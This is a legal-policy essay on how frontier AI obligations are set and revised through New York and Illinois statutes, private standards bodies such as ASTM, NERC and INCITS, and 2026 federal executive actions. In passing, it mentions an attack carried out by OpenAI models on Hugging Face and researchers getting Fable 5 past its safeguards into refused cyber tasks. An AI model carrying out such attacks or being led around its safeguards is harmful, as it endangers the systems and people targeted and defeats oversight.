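New York's State Administrative Procedure Act has a stricter timetable than the federal one. An agency must publish its proposal in the State Register, the state's weekly journal of rulemaking, and normally accept comments for at least 60 days. It must also publish a statement of the rule's expected costs and the alternatives it considered. If it revises the proposal substantially, it must accept comments for another 45 days. When it adopts the rule, it publishes an assessment of the comments, with its reasons for rejecting any significant alternatives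 suggested in them.

DFS followed this procedure in 2026 for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in instalments. It released a draft for informal comment in February, published the formal proposal on 15 July and took comments until 14 September, according to Mondaq's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations*. The process took about seven months from first draft to the end of the comment period, and DFS still had to write the final rule. Changes in the July version included a requirement that lenders notify customers at least seven days before a due date if they want to charge a late fee.

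An agency can act faster by adopting an emergency rule, which takes effect as soon as the agency files it with New York's Department of State. The agency must find that immediate adoption is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, and that waiting for comments would be contrary to the public interest. The rule expires after at most 90 days, but the agency can readopt it for 60 days at a time while it completes the ordinary procedure. An attack like the one OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face in July would give DFS a plausible reason to use this power. DFS would find an emergency rule harder to justify if it just wanted better frameworks in general.

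Anyone affected by a regulation can challenge it in a state court, which may annul it if it is arbitrary, if it goes beyond the agency's powers, or if the agency skipped the required procedure.

### Registration came first

DFS appears not to have proposed any regulation under the RAISE Act by early December 2026. But its office opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January. DFS appears to have issued the registration instructions without a comment period.

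That seems reasonable for most of the form. The Act itself requires a registration to include the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people. But it also requires the form to contain "all the information required by the office", and it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current registration. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

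The State Administrative Procedure Act exempts forms and instructions from rulemaking only if they are merely explanatory and have no legal effect of their own. DIGIT could add a box for a phone number to a form without making a rule. But if it added a box for the results of a developer's latest bioweapons tests, the developer could reasonably argue that the office had made a new rule without consulting anyone.

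DFS has already used guidance to set one deadline. The Act requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current DFS guidance makes these summaries due 30 days after the end of each quarter. This is a minor administrative choice, and a developer can still ask for a different schedule. But DFS could change the deadline without inviting comment, as long as it stayed within what the Act allows.

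The department has governed by guidance for much longer in other fields. It supervised issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, partly through a letter it sent the industry in June 2022. Mondaq's *New York DFS Proposes New Payment Stablecoin Regulation* reports that the department released a draft regulation to replace that letter only in June 2026. The department had unusual leverage over these issuers because they operated under charters and individual agreements with it. AI developers need no licence from DIGIT. They file a statement, and the Act has no step for the office to approve it, so a developer could more safely ignore guidance it thought went too far.

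The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Act gives the centre no formal role, so a developer can disregard its criticism. DIGIT could still use the centre's findings to help justify a proposed regulation, or in its annual report, which from 2028 may recommend changes to the Act.

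### Who decides what an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers' duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

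Under the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks a developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. For example, if a developer changes its framework to promise cyber tests once a year instead of every six months, the auditor checks for annual tests from then on.

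The audit does make unpublished amendments riskier. An Illinois auditor must also check compliance with the amendment rule copied from California, because it is in the same section. If a developer decides that a change is too minor to publish, the auditor, who sees unredacted documents, could disagree. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send a copy to the attorney general, who can seek penalties.

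The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework makes the company's models acceptably safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, but this is true only of whether a company keeps its promises.

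The Act's only reference to outside rules for auditors is the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which names no document, edition or publisher. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body, issues for audits of private companies' accounts. If a court read the phrase that way, the phrase would be an open reference, and the institute's board could change part of an Illinois auditor's duties by revising its standards.

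Those standards were written for financial statements, though. They can help an auditor decide how much evidence to collect, but not so much whether a hacking test was run properly. For that, the auditor would have to rely on "best practices", which the Act gives nobody the job of writing. The audit firms and the developers who hire them will probably work these out between themselves, with no duty to consult the public. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that Illinois has no system for licensing or overseeing auditors either. The Act bars financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may choose another one next year.

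The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the state agency in charge, can't easily fill these gaps because the Act has no general rulemaking clause like New York's. The Act lets the agency set up reporting channels, design the registration form, charge fees and recommend changes in a yearly report to the legislature, first due by 1 January 2029.

New York has copied California's system for substituting federal documents for the state's incident-reporting rules, and its office must designate those documents by regulation. The strongest power of Illinois's agency is to designate federal documents "on its website". A developer that follows one is treated as complying with the whole Act, including the audit requirement, so the document must require audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. The legislature's choice of a website suggests that it wanted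 something quicker than the state's general procedure for regulations, though an opponent might argue that a designation is really a rule and needs public comment under that procedure. Once a document is designated, federal officials could change developers' duties by revising it, as in California.

### Adding an emergency shutdown plan

Suppose both states wanted every framework to include an emergency shutdown plan. In New York, DIGIT could propose a regulation requiring developers to describe one. If the proposal appeared in the State Register in the first week of January 2027, the comment period would end in early March and the rule could follow soon afterwards. Autumn would be more realistic if the process began with an informal draft and moved at the pace of the rules on instalment loans. An emergency rule could apply the same day, if DFS could defend its claim of an emergency in court.

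In Illinois only the General Assembly could add the item. The agency could perhaps ask about shutdown plans on its registration form, but the answer would not become part of the framework. An auditor could recommend a plan, and the developer could decline. Illinois developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028, so a bill passed in the spring of 2027 could still add the item before anyone had to comply with the original ten.

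New York, too, would probably need a statute to require a working shutdown mechanism, but passing one would not necessarily take longer than adopting a regulation. A senator introduced the bill rewriting the RAISE Act on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed the changes 11 weeks later. She and the legislature had agreed on the main points before the bill was introduced, which is rare. The public had fewer rights in that process than it would have over a DFS regulation, because legislators have no legal duty to take comments or to explain why they rejected them.

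## Industry standards in American law: toys, the power grid and frontier AI

Illinois left its AI auditors to follow standards that the state neither wrote nor named. Other American laws also rely on private standards, but they usually specify which edition applies and who can reject a new one. Toy makers and electricity companies have worked under such laws for years. AI developers may eventually do so too, since a private American committee began work in June 2026 on a standard for managing the risks of frontier models.

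### Naming an edition

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and a White House policy called OMB Circular A-119 direct federal agencies to use private consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under the circular, a consensus body should be open and balanced, provide due process and a right of appeal, and seek general agreement, though not unanimity.

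An agency, rather than the circular, makes a standard binding by incorporating a single edition of it by reference. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish notice of the change, under the Code of Federal Regulations section *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

When an agency expects nobody to oppose a change, it can issue a direct final rule, which it publishes without proposing it first and withdraws if anyone submits a significant adverse comment.

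### Paying to read the law

Private bodies usually hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies. American toy makers must by law follow the current toy standard, ASTM F963, which a dealer's listing, Document Center's *ASTM-F963 Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety*, priced at $125. A federal rule that incorporates a standard must state where people can examine it, according to the eCFR. For toys, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) directed readers to a free read-only copy on the publisher's website, or to an appointment at the commission's office in Maryland.

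The publisher, ASTM International, is a private standards body. In 2013 it and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted scans of their standards online. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2023), the trial court first ruled for the standards bodies, and an appeals court sent the case back. The trial court then reviewed the documents one at a time and found that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that posting the others was infringement.

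The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in September 2023 that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use. The standards bodies had shown little evidence of lost sales. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the court warned that it might have ruled differently if a company had copied the standards for profit. It also did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. ASTM can therefore still charge for the toy standard.

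The standards bodies say sales pay for the drafting. If they lost that income, they would have to charge participants more or find sponsors, which would probably increase the influence of large companies. But people can hardly object to a revision if they can't compare it with the previous edition, and a read-only copy makes that awkward. Lisa Milice, a parent, challenged a federal rule adopting an infant bath seat standard that she would have had to buy. The same appeals court dismissed her case in 2021 because she had filed it too late.

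If an AI standard contained actual test questions, publishing them would let developers train models on the answers, so the committee would have a good reason to keep part of a binding document secret.

### Toys: a revision becomes law unless the commission objects

In 2008 Congress made ASTM's toy standard, F963, mandatory for toys sold in the United States. Later revisions also become mandatory unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) objects. ASTM must notify the commission when it proposes a revision, and the commission then has 90 days to tell ASTM that the revision does not improve safety. Otherwise, the revision becomes law 180 days after the notice. The commission may also adopt only a section of a revision.

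ASTM's toy subcommittee drafted the 2023 edition of F963 by voting on separate proposals. Its chair was a senior vice president of the industry's trade association, according to The Toy Association's *ASTM International Publishes Revised F963 Toy Standard*. Members can hold up a proposal by objecting. The Toy Association's *Toy Association Monitors Revision Process for F963 Toy Standard* describes a round of five proposals in which only the one on noise passed as written, and the subcommittee prepared new ballots on the others.

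ASTM approved the new edition on 1 August 2023 and notified the commission on 23 October. On 2 November the commission invited public comments on how the changes would affect safety, and it received two. The Consumer Federation of America and Kids in Danger, a child-safety group, jointly supported the revision but asked for more work on toys that expand in water. SGS, a Swiss company, said the requirements for those toys could be stricter. The commissioners voted 4–0 to allow the revision, and the commission published a direct final rule on 18 January 2024, three days before its deadline to object. The new standard took effect on 20 April.

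CPSC invited adverse comments on that rule until 20 February, but those comments couldn't have stopped the standard. Congress had already provided that the revision would become law by default, so the rule only updated the printed regulations. CPSC therefore found ordinary notice and comment "unnecessary". The 90 days had also expired by 20 February. Anyone who wanted to influence the result had to take part in ASTM's drafting or answer the November notice.

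A technical update can also contain a judgement about acceptable harm. In its 2017 edition, ASTM added a clause without a ballot that exempted push and pull toys from a noise limit of 85 decibels. The commission rejected that clause and accepted the rest of the edition. The 2023 edition set a limit of 94 decibels for these toys when a child is moving them, and the commission found this as safe as the old limit. Its main reason was that a standing toddler's ear is about 63.5 centimetres from the noise, while the old calculation had assumed 25 centimetres.

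Distance explains only part of the increase. The new calculation also allows 92.3 decibels at the child's ear, where the old one used 90. With the old figure, the limit would have been about 92 decibels instead of 94. The change may be reasonable, since the standard already listed 92.3 as a recommended value, based on an hour and a half of play. But it was a decision about how much noise a toddler should hear, and neither of the two comments mentioned it, according to the commission's summary.

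The commission can also write stricter rules itself, using notice and comment. It did this for water beads, small balls that swell when soaked and can block a child's intestine, after its staff found that beads which passed the 2023 standard could still be dangerous. The commission's limits on the beads' size and chemical content took effect on 12 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *A New Federal Safety Standard for Water Bead Toys Now in Effect* (2026). SGS and the consumer groups had raised the problem more than two years earlier.

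The default procedure looks much faster if one counts only its 180 days, which begin after the private committee has finished. Six years separated the 2017 and 2023 editions of the toy standard. Congress set up a similar procedure for baby products. Under it, CPSC (2026) published a direct final rule in May 2026 to move toddler beds from a 2019 standard to a 2026 one.

An AI safety agency with a 90-day veto would have a harder job than CPSC, which could compare the two toy standards clause by clause because it knew how batteries and loud noises injure children. It's much less clear how anyone would establish within 90 days that a new test for dangerous AI capabilities was an improvement, and if the agency was still unsure at the deadline, the revision would become law. Congress could instead make a revision lapse unless the agency approved it.

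### The power grid: industry drafts and the regulator approves

Electricity companies must follow reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, develops and enforces. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC, and under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, no standard takes effect until FERC approves it as fair and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.

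If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on "a specific matter" and set a deadline. The Act requires NERC to give notice, invite public comment and balance competing interests when it develops standards, so outsiders have a legal right to be heard before a draft reaches the government.

A cybersecurity standard for detecting intruders who are already inside a utility's network went through this process twice.

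| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write the standard. |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | NERC takes comments on three drafts. |
| June 2024 | NERC files the standard, called CIP-015-1. |
| June 2025 | FERC approves it and orders a wider version within about a year. |
| July and August 2025 | NERC takes comments on the plan for the revision. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | NERC takes comments on the revised draft, CIP-015-2. |
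| 5 March 2026 | The final ballot closes. |
| 10 August 2026 | FERC approves the revision. |
| October 2029 | The revision takes effect for the first group of systems. |

The wider version was needed because the industry drafters had written a narrower standard than FERC wanted. FERC had asked for monitoring across a "CIP-networked environment", a term it did not define. After receiving comments on the first draft, the drafting team left out some systems that control who can log in to the network or enter the building, according to NERC's project page. NERC argued that utilities should concentrate their limited resources on the most critical networks.

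FERC replied in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) that attackers could compromise the omitted systems and use them to get inside. It couldn't add those systems to the text itself, so it approved the narrower standard and ordered NERC to extend it. FERC had first invited public comments and received five submissions, one filed jointly by five trade associations.

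NERC's process then worked fairly quickly. Companies and other registered voters cast 251 votes on the revision, with 87 per cent approval under NERC's weighted count, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC groups its voters into segments, such as transmission owners, large customers and regulators, so that no group can outvote the rest through numbers alone. NERC's board adopted the revision in June and filed it on 1 July, and FERC approved it in only 40 days. *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, from Dragos, a company that sells network monitoring, adds that the drafting team included shared computing infrastructure without being told to.

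The slowest part of the process comes after approval. The last systems don't have to comply until October 2031, nearly nine years after FERC's first order. Utilities need time to install equipment in remote substations, whereas an AI developer would not need that time to change a software test. NERC sped up the earlier drafting stage by waiving its usual minimum comment periods. The last comment period for CIP-015-1 ran from 5 to 17 April 2024, so anybody outside the industry had less than two weeks to analyse the draft and respond.

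Lawyers disagree about how precisely FERC may instruct NERC. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* explains that the Act lets FERC demand a change on a specific matter but not rewrite the standard itself, though a sufficiently specific demand comes close to rewriting it. The industry can narrow a vague order, as happened here, but its vote means little if FERC dictates every detail. Under a special rule it first used in 2024, NERC's board can put forward a standard that FERC has ordered even if the voters have rejected it.

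FERC is now using this power on data centres that run AI and other computing. NERC has documented several disturbances in which computing facilities helped destabilise the grid. In March 2026, NERC planned to file the first standards for such facilities by 31 December. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", so its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, required NERC to meet that date. NERC scheduled the drafts for public comment on 19 August, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2026).

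That leaves five and a half months from the order to the filing, compared with 17 months for CIP-015-1. In February, NERC's board had also accepted recommendations to speed up its procedures, as Mitchell describes in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*.

The Constitution provides a reason to keep a public body in charge of the final decision. American courts do not let Congress hand its lawmaking power to private organisations, but these may assist an agency that keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme partly because the private company that helped to run it was subordinate to the federal regulator. FERC's approval gives the grid model a strong defence on this point. The toy model is more open to challenge because a revision can become law without the commission's approval, although the commission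 can prevent that by objecting in time.

### A standard for frontier AI

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and checks that they follow its procedural rules. It does not usually write standards itself. On 16 June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* announced a project at one of the organisations it accredits, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). The project, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, covers risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including their potential to help create cyber and biological threats.

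The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, endorsed the work, saying the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". INCITS was still looking for people to help write it at that point. The project's number, 594202x, ends with a placeholder for the year of publication.

ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to contact INCITS if they wanted to contribute. Under ANSI's general rules, the Essential Requirements, anyone whom a standard directly and materially affects may participate. The rules forbid "undue financial barriers" but don't require free membership, and INCITS charges annual fees. A small organisation's bigger cost is likely to be paying someone who understands frontier AI to attend meetings and read drafts, possibly for years.

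The same rules govern what happens to a draft:

- **Votes.** Approval requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity. The developer of the standard, in this case INCITS, sets the exact threshold in its own procedures.
- **Comments.** The public gets at least 30 days, and longer if the text is harder to obtain. The committee must consider each objection and answer it in writing. If it can't resolve one, it must show the objection to the voting members, who may then change their votes.
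- **Appeals.** Somebody who believes the committee broke its procedures can appeal to INCITS and then to ANSI. ANSI's reviewers decide whether the committee treated a technical objection fairly, and leave the question of whether the objection was correct to the committee.

These duties are closer to federal notice and comment than anything in California's law is. But a draft can be hard to notice. ANSI announces new projects and comment periods in a weekly bulletin, and calls for comment take up about 90 pages of the 19 December 2025 issue, according to its contents page (ANSI, 2025). A biosecurity researcher with no connection to standards work would be unlikely to read it.

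ANSI's rules also require a committee to revise, reaffirm or withdraw each standard at least every five years. A committee can revise sooner, but five years is a long time for AI tests. Anthropic retired CyberGym within five months of recommending it as a better cyber test. The INCITS standard may stay current for longer if it describes a process for choosing tests instead of naming the tests, but developers would probably go on choosing them.

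State law could give the finished standard some legal effect without naming it. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer's safety framework must address how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could promise in its framework to follow the INCITS standard, which would make the standard enforceable against it. If it promised to follow "the current edition", the committee could change the developer's legal duties by voting to revise the standard.

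### Whose consensus is it?

Standards bodies defend this system by arguing that a balanced committee makes rules people will accept. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS AI committee, calls standardisation "the bridge between breakthrough innovation and public trust". The United States has long made standards this way. Gesmer and Updegrove (2023), in *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws “Incorporated By Reference” is Fair Use*, contrast its private, "bottom up" standards with the government-led ones of most other countries. Companies know where a requirement would be expensive or useless, and their competitors and customers have reasons to correct them when they exaggerate.

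Critics object that the process is open mainly to organisations that can afford to use it. INCITS's *AI*, a web page archived in 2024, lists a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, runs INCITS. A partial membership list in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, also archived in 2024, includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also John Deere and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente, which are more likely to use AI than to build frontier models. European standards committees face the same complaint.

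ANSI's balance rules address part of this. Under its usual test, no single category of interest should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on other standards. It therefore matters whether a frontier AI standard is classified as a safety standard, because a category with a third of the votes could not approve it alone, but one with just under half might come close. The result also depends on how the categories are defined. A model developer, a chip maker and a cloud company could count as separate interests, although all three make money when AI companies build larger models. The test also limits only votes, and the people with time to write the draft have much of the influence in a committee.

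The toy and grid cases are better evidence than the general arguments, and they partly support the critics. ASTM's consensus process let through a noise exemption that nobody had voted on. NERC's process, with its balanced voting, produced a monitoring standard with a gap that the regulator considered serious. The committees' procedures didn't catch these problems without outside review, and in each case a public agency corrected the problem. But neither case shows that companies deliberately weakened a standard, and both committees later produced revisions that the agencies accepted.

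The government has no established way to judge the results of AI standards. A 2026 NIST report only sketches a possible approach to evaluating whether they promote innovation, minimise harm and increase public trust. Until an agency can do that, it would rely largely on the expertise of the people who wrote a new edition when deciding whether to veto it. An agency would be much better placed to decide if it had its own testing staff or paid independent experts to join the committee.

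### If a law named no edition at all

If a law required developers to manage catastrophic risks according to "widely accepted" practices, much as some bills in Congress refer to industry practice, its wording would never need updating. The Office of the Federal Register would have no document to approve, and no agency would have to announce that the requirement had changed. A developer would learn what the law had required when a regulator or court later decided the question, probably after hearing expert witnesses on both sides.

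A published INCITS standard would be good but not conclusive evidence of accepted practice. A developer could argue that its competitors had not yet adopted the newest edition, or a regulator could argue that they had all gone beyond it. The old and new editions might both count as accepted practice for a while. Under the toy law, by contrast, a manufacturer can look up the date on which a new edition becomes binding.

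A legal standard based on what is "widely accepted" would also work differently in the frontier AI industry. Thousands of companies make toys, so one of them can't do much to change what is widely accepted, but only a handful train frontier models. If four of them stopped running an expensive test, they could reasonably say that the test was no longer accepted practice, and they would have changed what the law requires without a committee vote or a comment period. They wouldn't need to coordinate, since each could notice that the others had stopped.

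American courts have usually refused to give an industry's habits that much authority. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Most tug operators didn't supply radios, but the appeals court held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A statute that made "widely accepted" practice the legal test would prevent courts from ruling that an industry's usual practice was inadequate. A law could preserve that power by treating accepted practice as a minimum and separately requiring reasonable care.

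## Washington in 2026: executive orders, export controls and a company accord

In 2026 frontier AI developers faced federal requirements that did not come from a new statute. On 2 June President Donald Trump asked developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two such models. In September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The public had no comment period on any of these measures, and much of their operative text is secret.

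### The June order and its classified test

According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 gave the departments of the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Department of War, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House, but doesn't have to consult anyone outside government. The order tells the departments to "develop and maintain" the test, so they could presumably replace a benchmark very quickly once it became too easy for the best models, and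 the director could change the threshold just as quickly. The departments share results with developers only "as appropriate".

No public agency in the earlier cases could change a test this fast. But if a new test also changed which models were covered, only the government and the companies it briefs would know.

The departments had to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", the only outsiders with a role. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, so the public may wait longer than that. Mondaq reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

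Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a developer couldn't sue just because officials had ignored that clause.

The order also gave security agencies more control over testing. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally.

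On 4 August the White House briefed a few invited companies on the finished framework. It did not plan to publish the document, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a practical worry that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

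### The letter of 12 June

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

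The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic answered that other released models could already do the same things. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the public saw this letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

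Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps that both depended on private decisions about who could be trusted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

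Those terms now function much like a regulation for one company. Commerce and Anthropic negotiated them privately and can presumably renegotiate them the same way. Other developers can't tell whether the same terms would apply to them.

It's doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user who sends Fable 5 a prompt never sees its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on millions of the original's answers. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible.

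Legion, a litigation-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Access returned eight days later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that a 19-day shutdown will always end before a court can rule on it, but it would also have to show that it was likely to face another such shutdown.

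### OpenAI's limited launch and the charge of licensing

On the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but said it was acting at the government's request. It did not want this process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad release.

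OpenAI does not seem to have received a formal order. Critics argue that it didn't need one, because it had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same charge from the right.

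Before the Anthropic letter, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But Commerce cited a statute, and in OpenAI's case there was no permit rule for a court to strike down.

The evidence for licensing in practice is good for June and July but much weaker after that. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part or what the reviews found. No developer seems to have publicly refused a review, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did.

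*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, listed other things the public could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The non-profit Protect Democracy tried to get the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September the government sent it 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement with the group the month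 before.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The only record the government cited on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. The earliest message was from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

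### Interpretations and policy statements

The President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the executive order itself needed no comment period. The departments that wrote the framework are agencies and would normally have to use notice and comment for a binding rule, although they have several ways to avoid it.

Section 553 exempts *interpretive rules*, which explain what existing law means, and *general statements of policy*, in which an agency announces how it plans to use its discretion. The first exemption also covers changes to an interpretation, as the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed itself. An association of lenders argued that the department should have taken comments first, as the federal appeals court in Washington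 then required when an agency changed a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because an agency that can issue an interpretation without comments can also replace it without them. The agency may still have to give a fuller explanation if people had relied on the old interpretation.

Under *Perez*, Commerce could drop its opinions on cloud software without consulting the public. The 12 June letter went further than an interpretation can, because it imposed a new licence requirement that Anthropic could be penalised for ignoring. Anyone challenging the letter for skipping public comment would first have to show that it was a rule. The government would call it a decision about one company, which doesn't require notice and comment. The challenge would be stronger if Commerce sent other developers letters on the same terms, since that would look like a general policy.

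The framework raises a different problem, because guidance can be binding in practice even if the agency says it is not. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., addressed this in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). The EPA had issued a document telling state officials to check whether air-pollution permits required enough monitoring, with a disclaimer at the end that it was only guidance. The court struck it down because the EPA was treating it as law. Under the court's test, guidance is binding in practice if agency staff treat it as controlling, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if the agency leads companies to believe it will reject their permits unless they comply.

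Calling the AI framework voluntary therefore wouldn't settle the matter. A challenger would have to show that officials delayed or punished a developer for staying out, or led developers to expect such treatment. The best available evidence is what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but both episodes came before the framework. Messages from August or September that made a release conditional on joining the framework would be much stronger evidence, but the government is withholding its messages to the companies from those months.

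The government would probably rely on *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), in which the same court upheld EPA guidance on pollution from coal mines. Mining companies felt pressure to follow the guidance because they could see what the EPA wanted, but the guidance didn't legally require them to do anything. The AI framework looks closer to that guidance unless a challenger can connect it to export controls. A developer that refuses a review has no permit to lose, but it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

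Finding someone to bring the case may be harder than arguing it. A court would want a challenger whom the framework had harmed. The developers who have read the framework need the government's goodwill for their next release, and almost no one else has seen it. The best candidate might be a security company that officials had left off the list of trusted partners while including its competitors.

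### Emergencies and military matters

An agency may also skip public comment for *good cause*, when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but must state its reasons in the rule. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the Washington appeals court accepted such reasons for rules that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered security threats. Officials had issued the rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued that waiting for comments could leave aircraft in danger.

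A cyber-capable model with broken safeguards might justify a similar finding. The framework would be harder to defend this way, because the departments had 60 days to write it and could have taken comments on an unclassified outline for 30 of them. They also published no finding of good cause, and the exemption depends on one.

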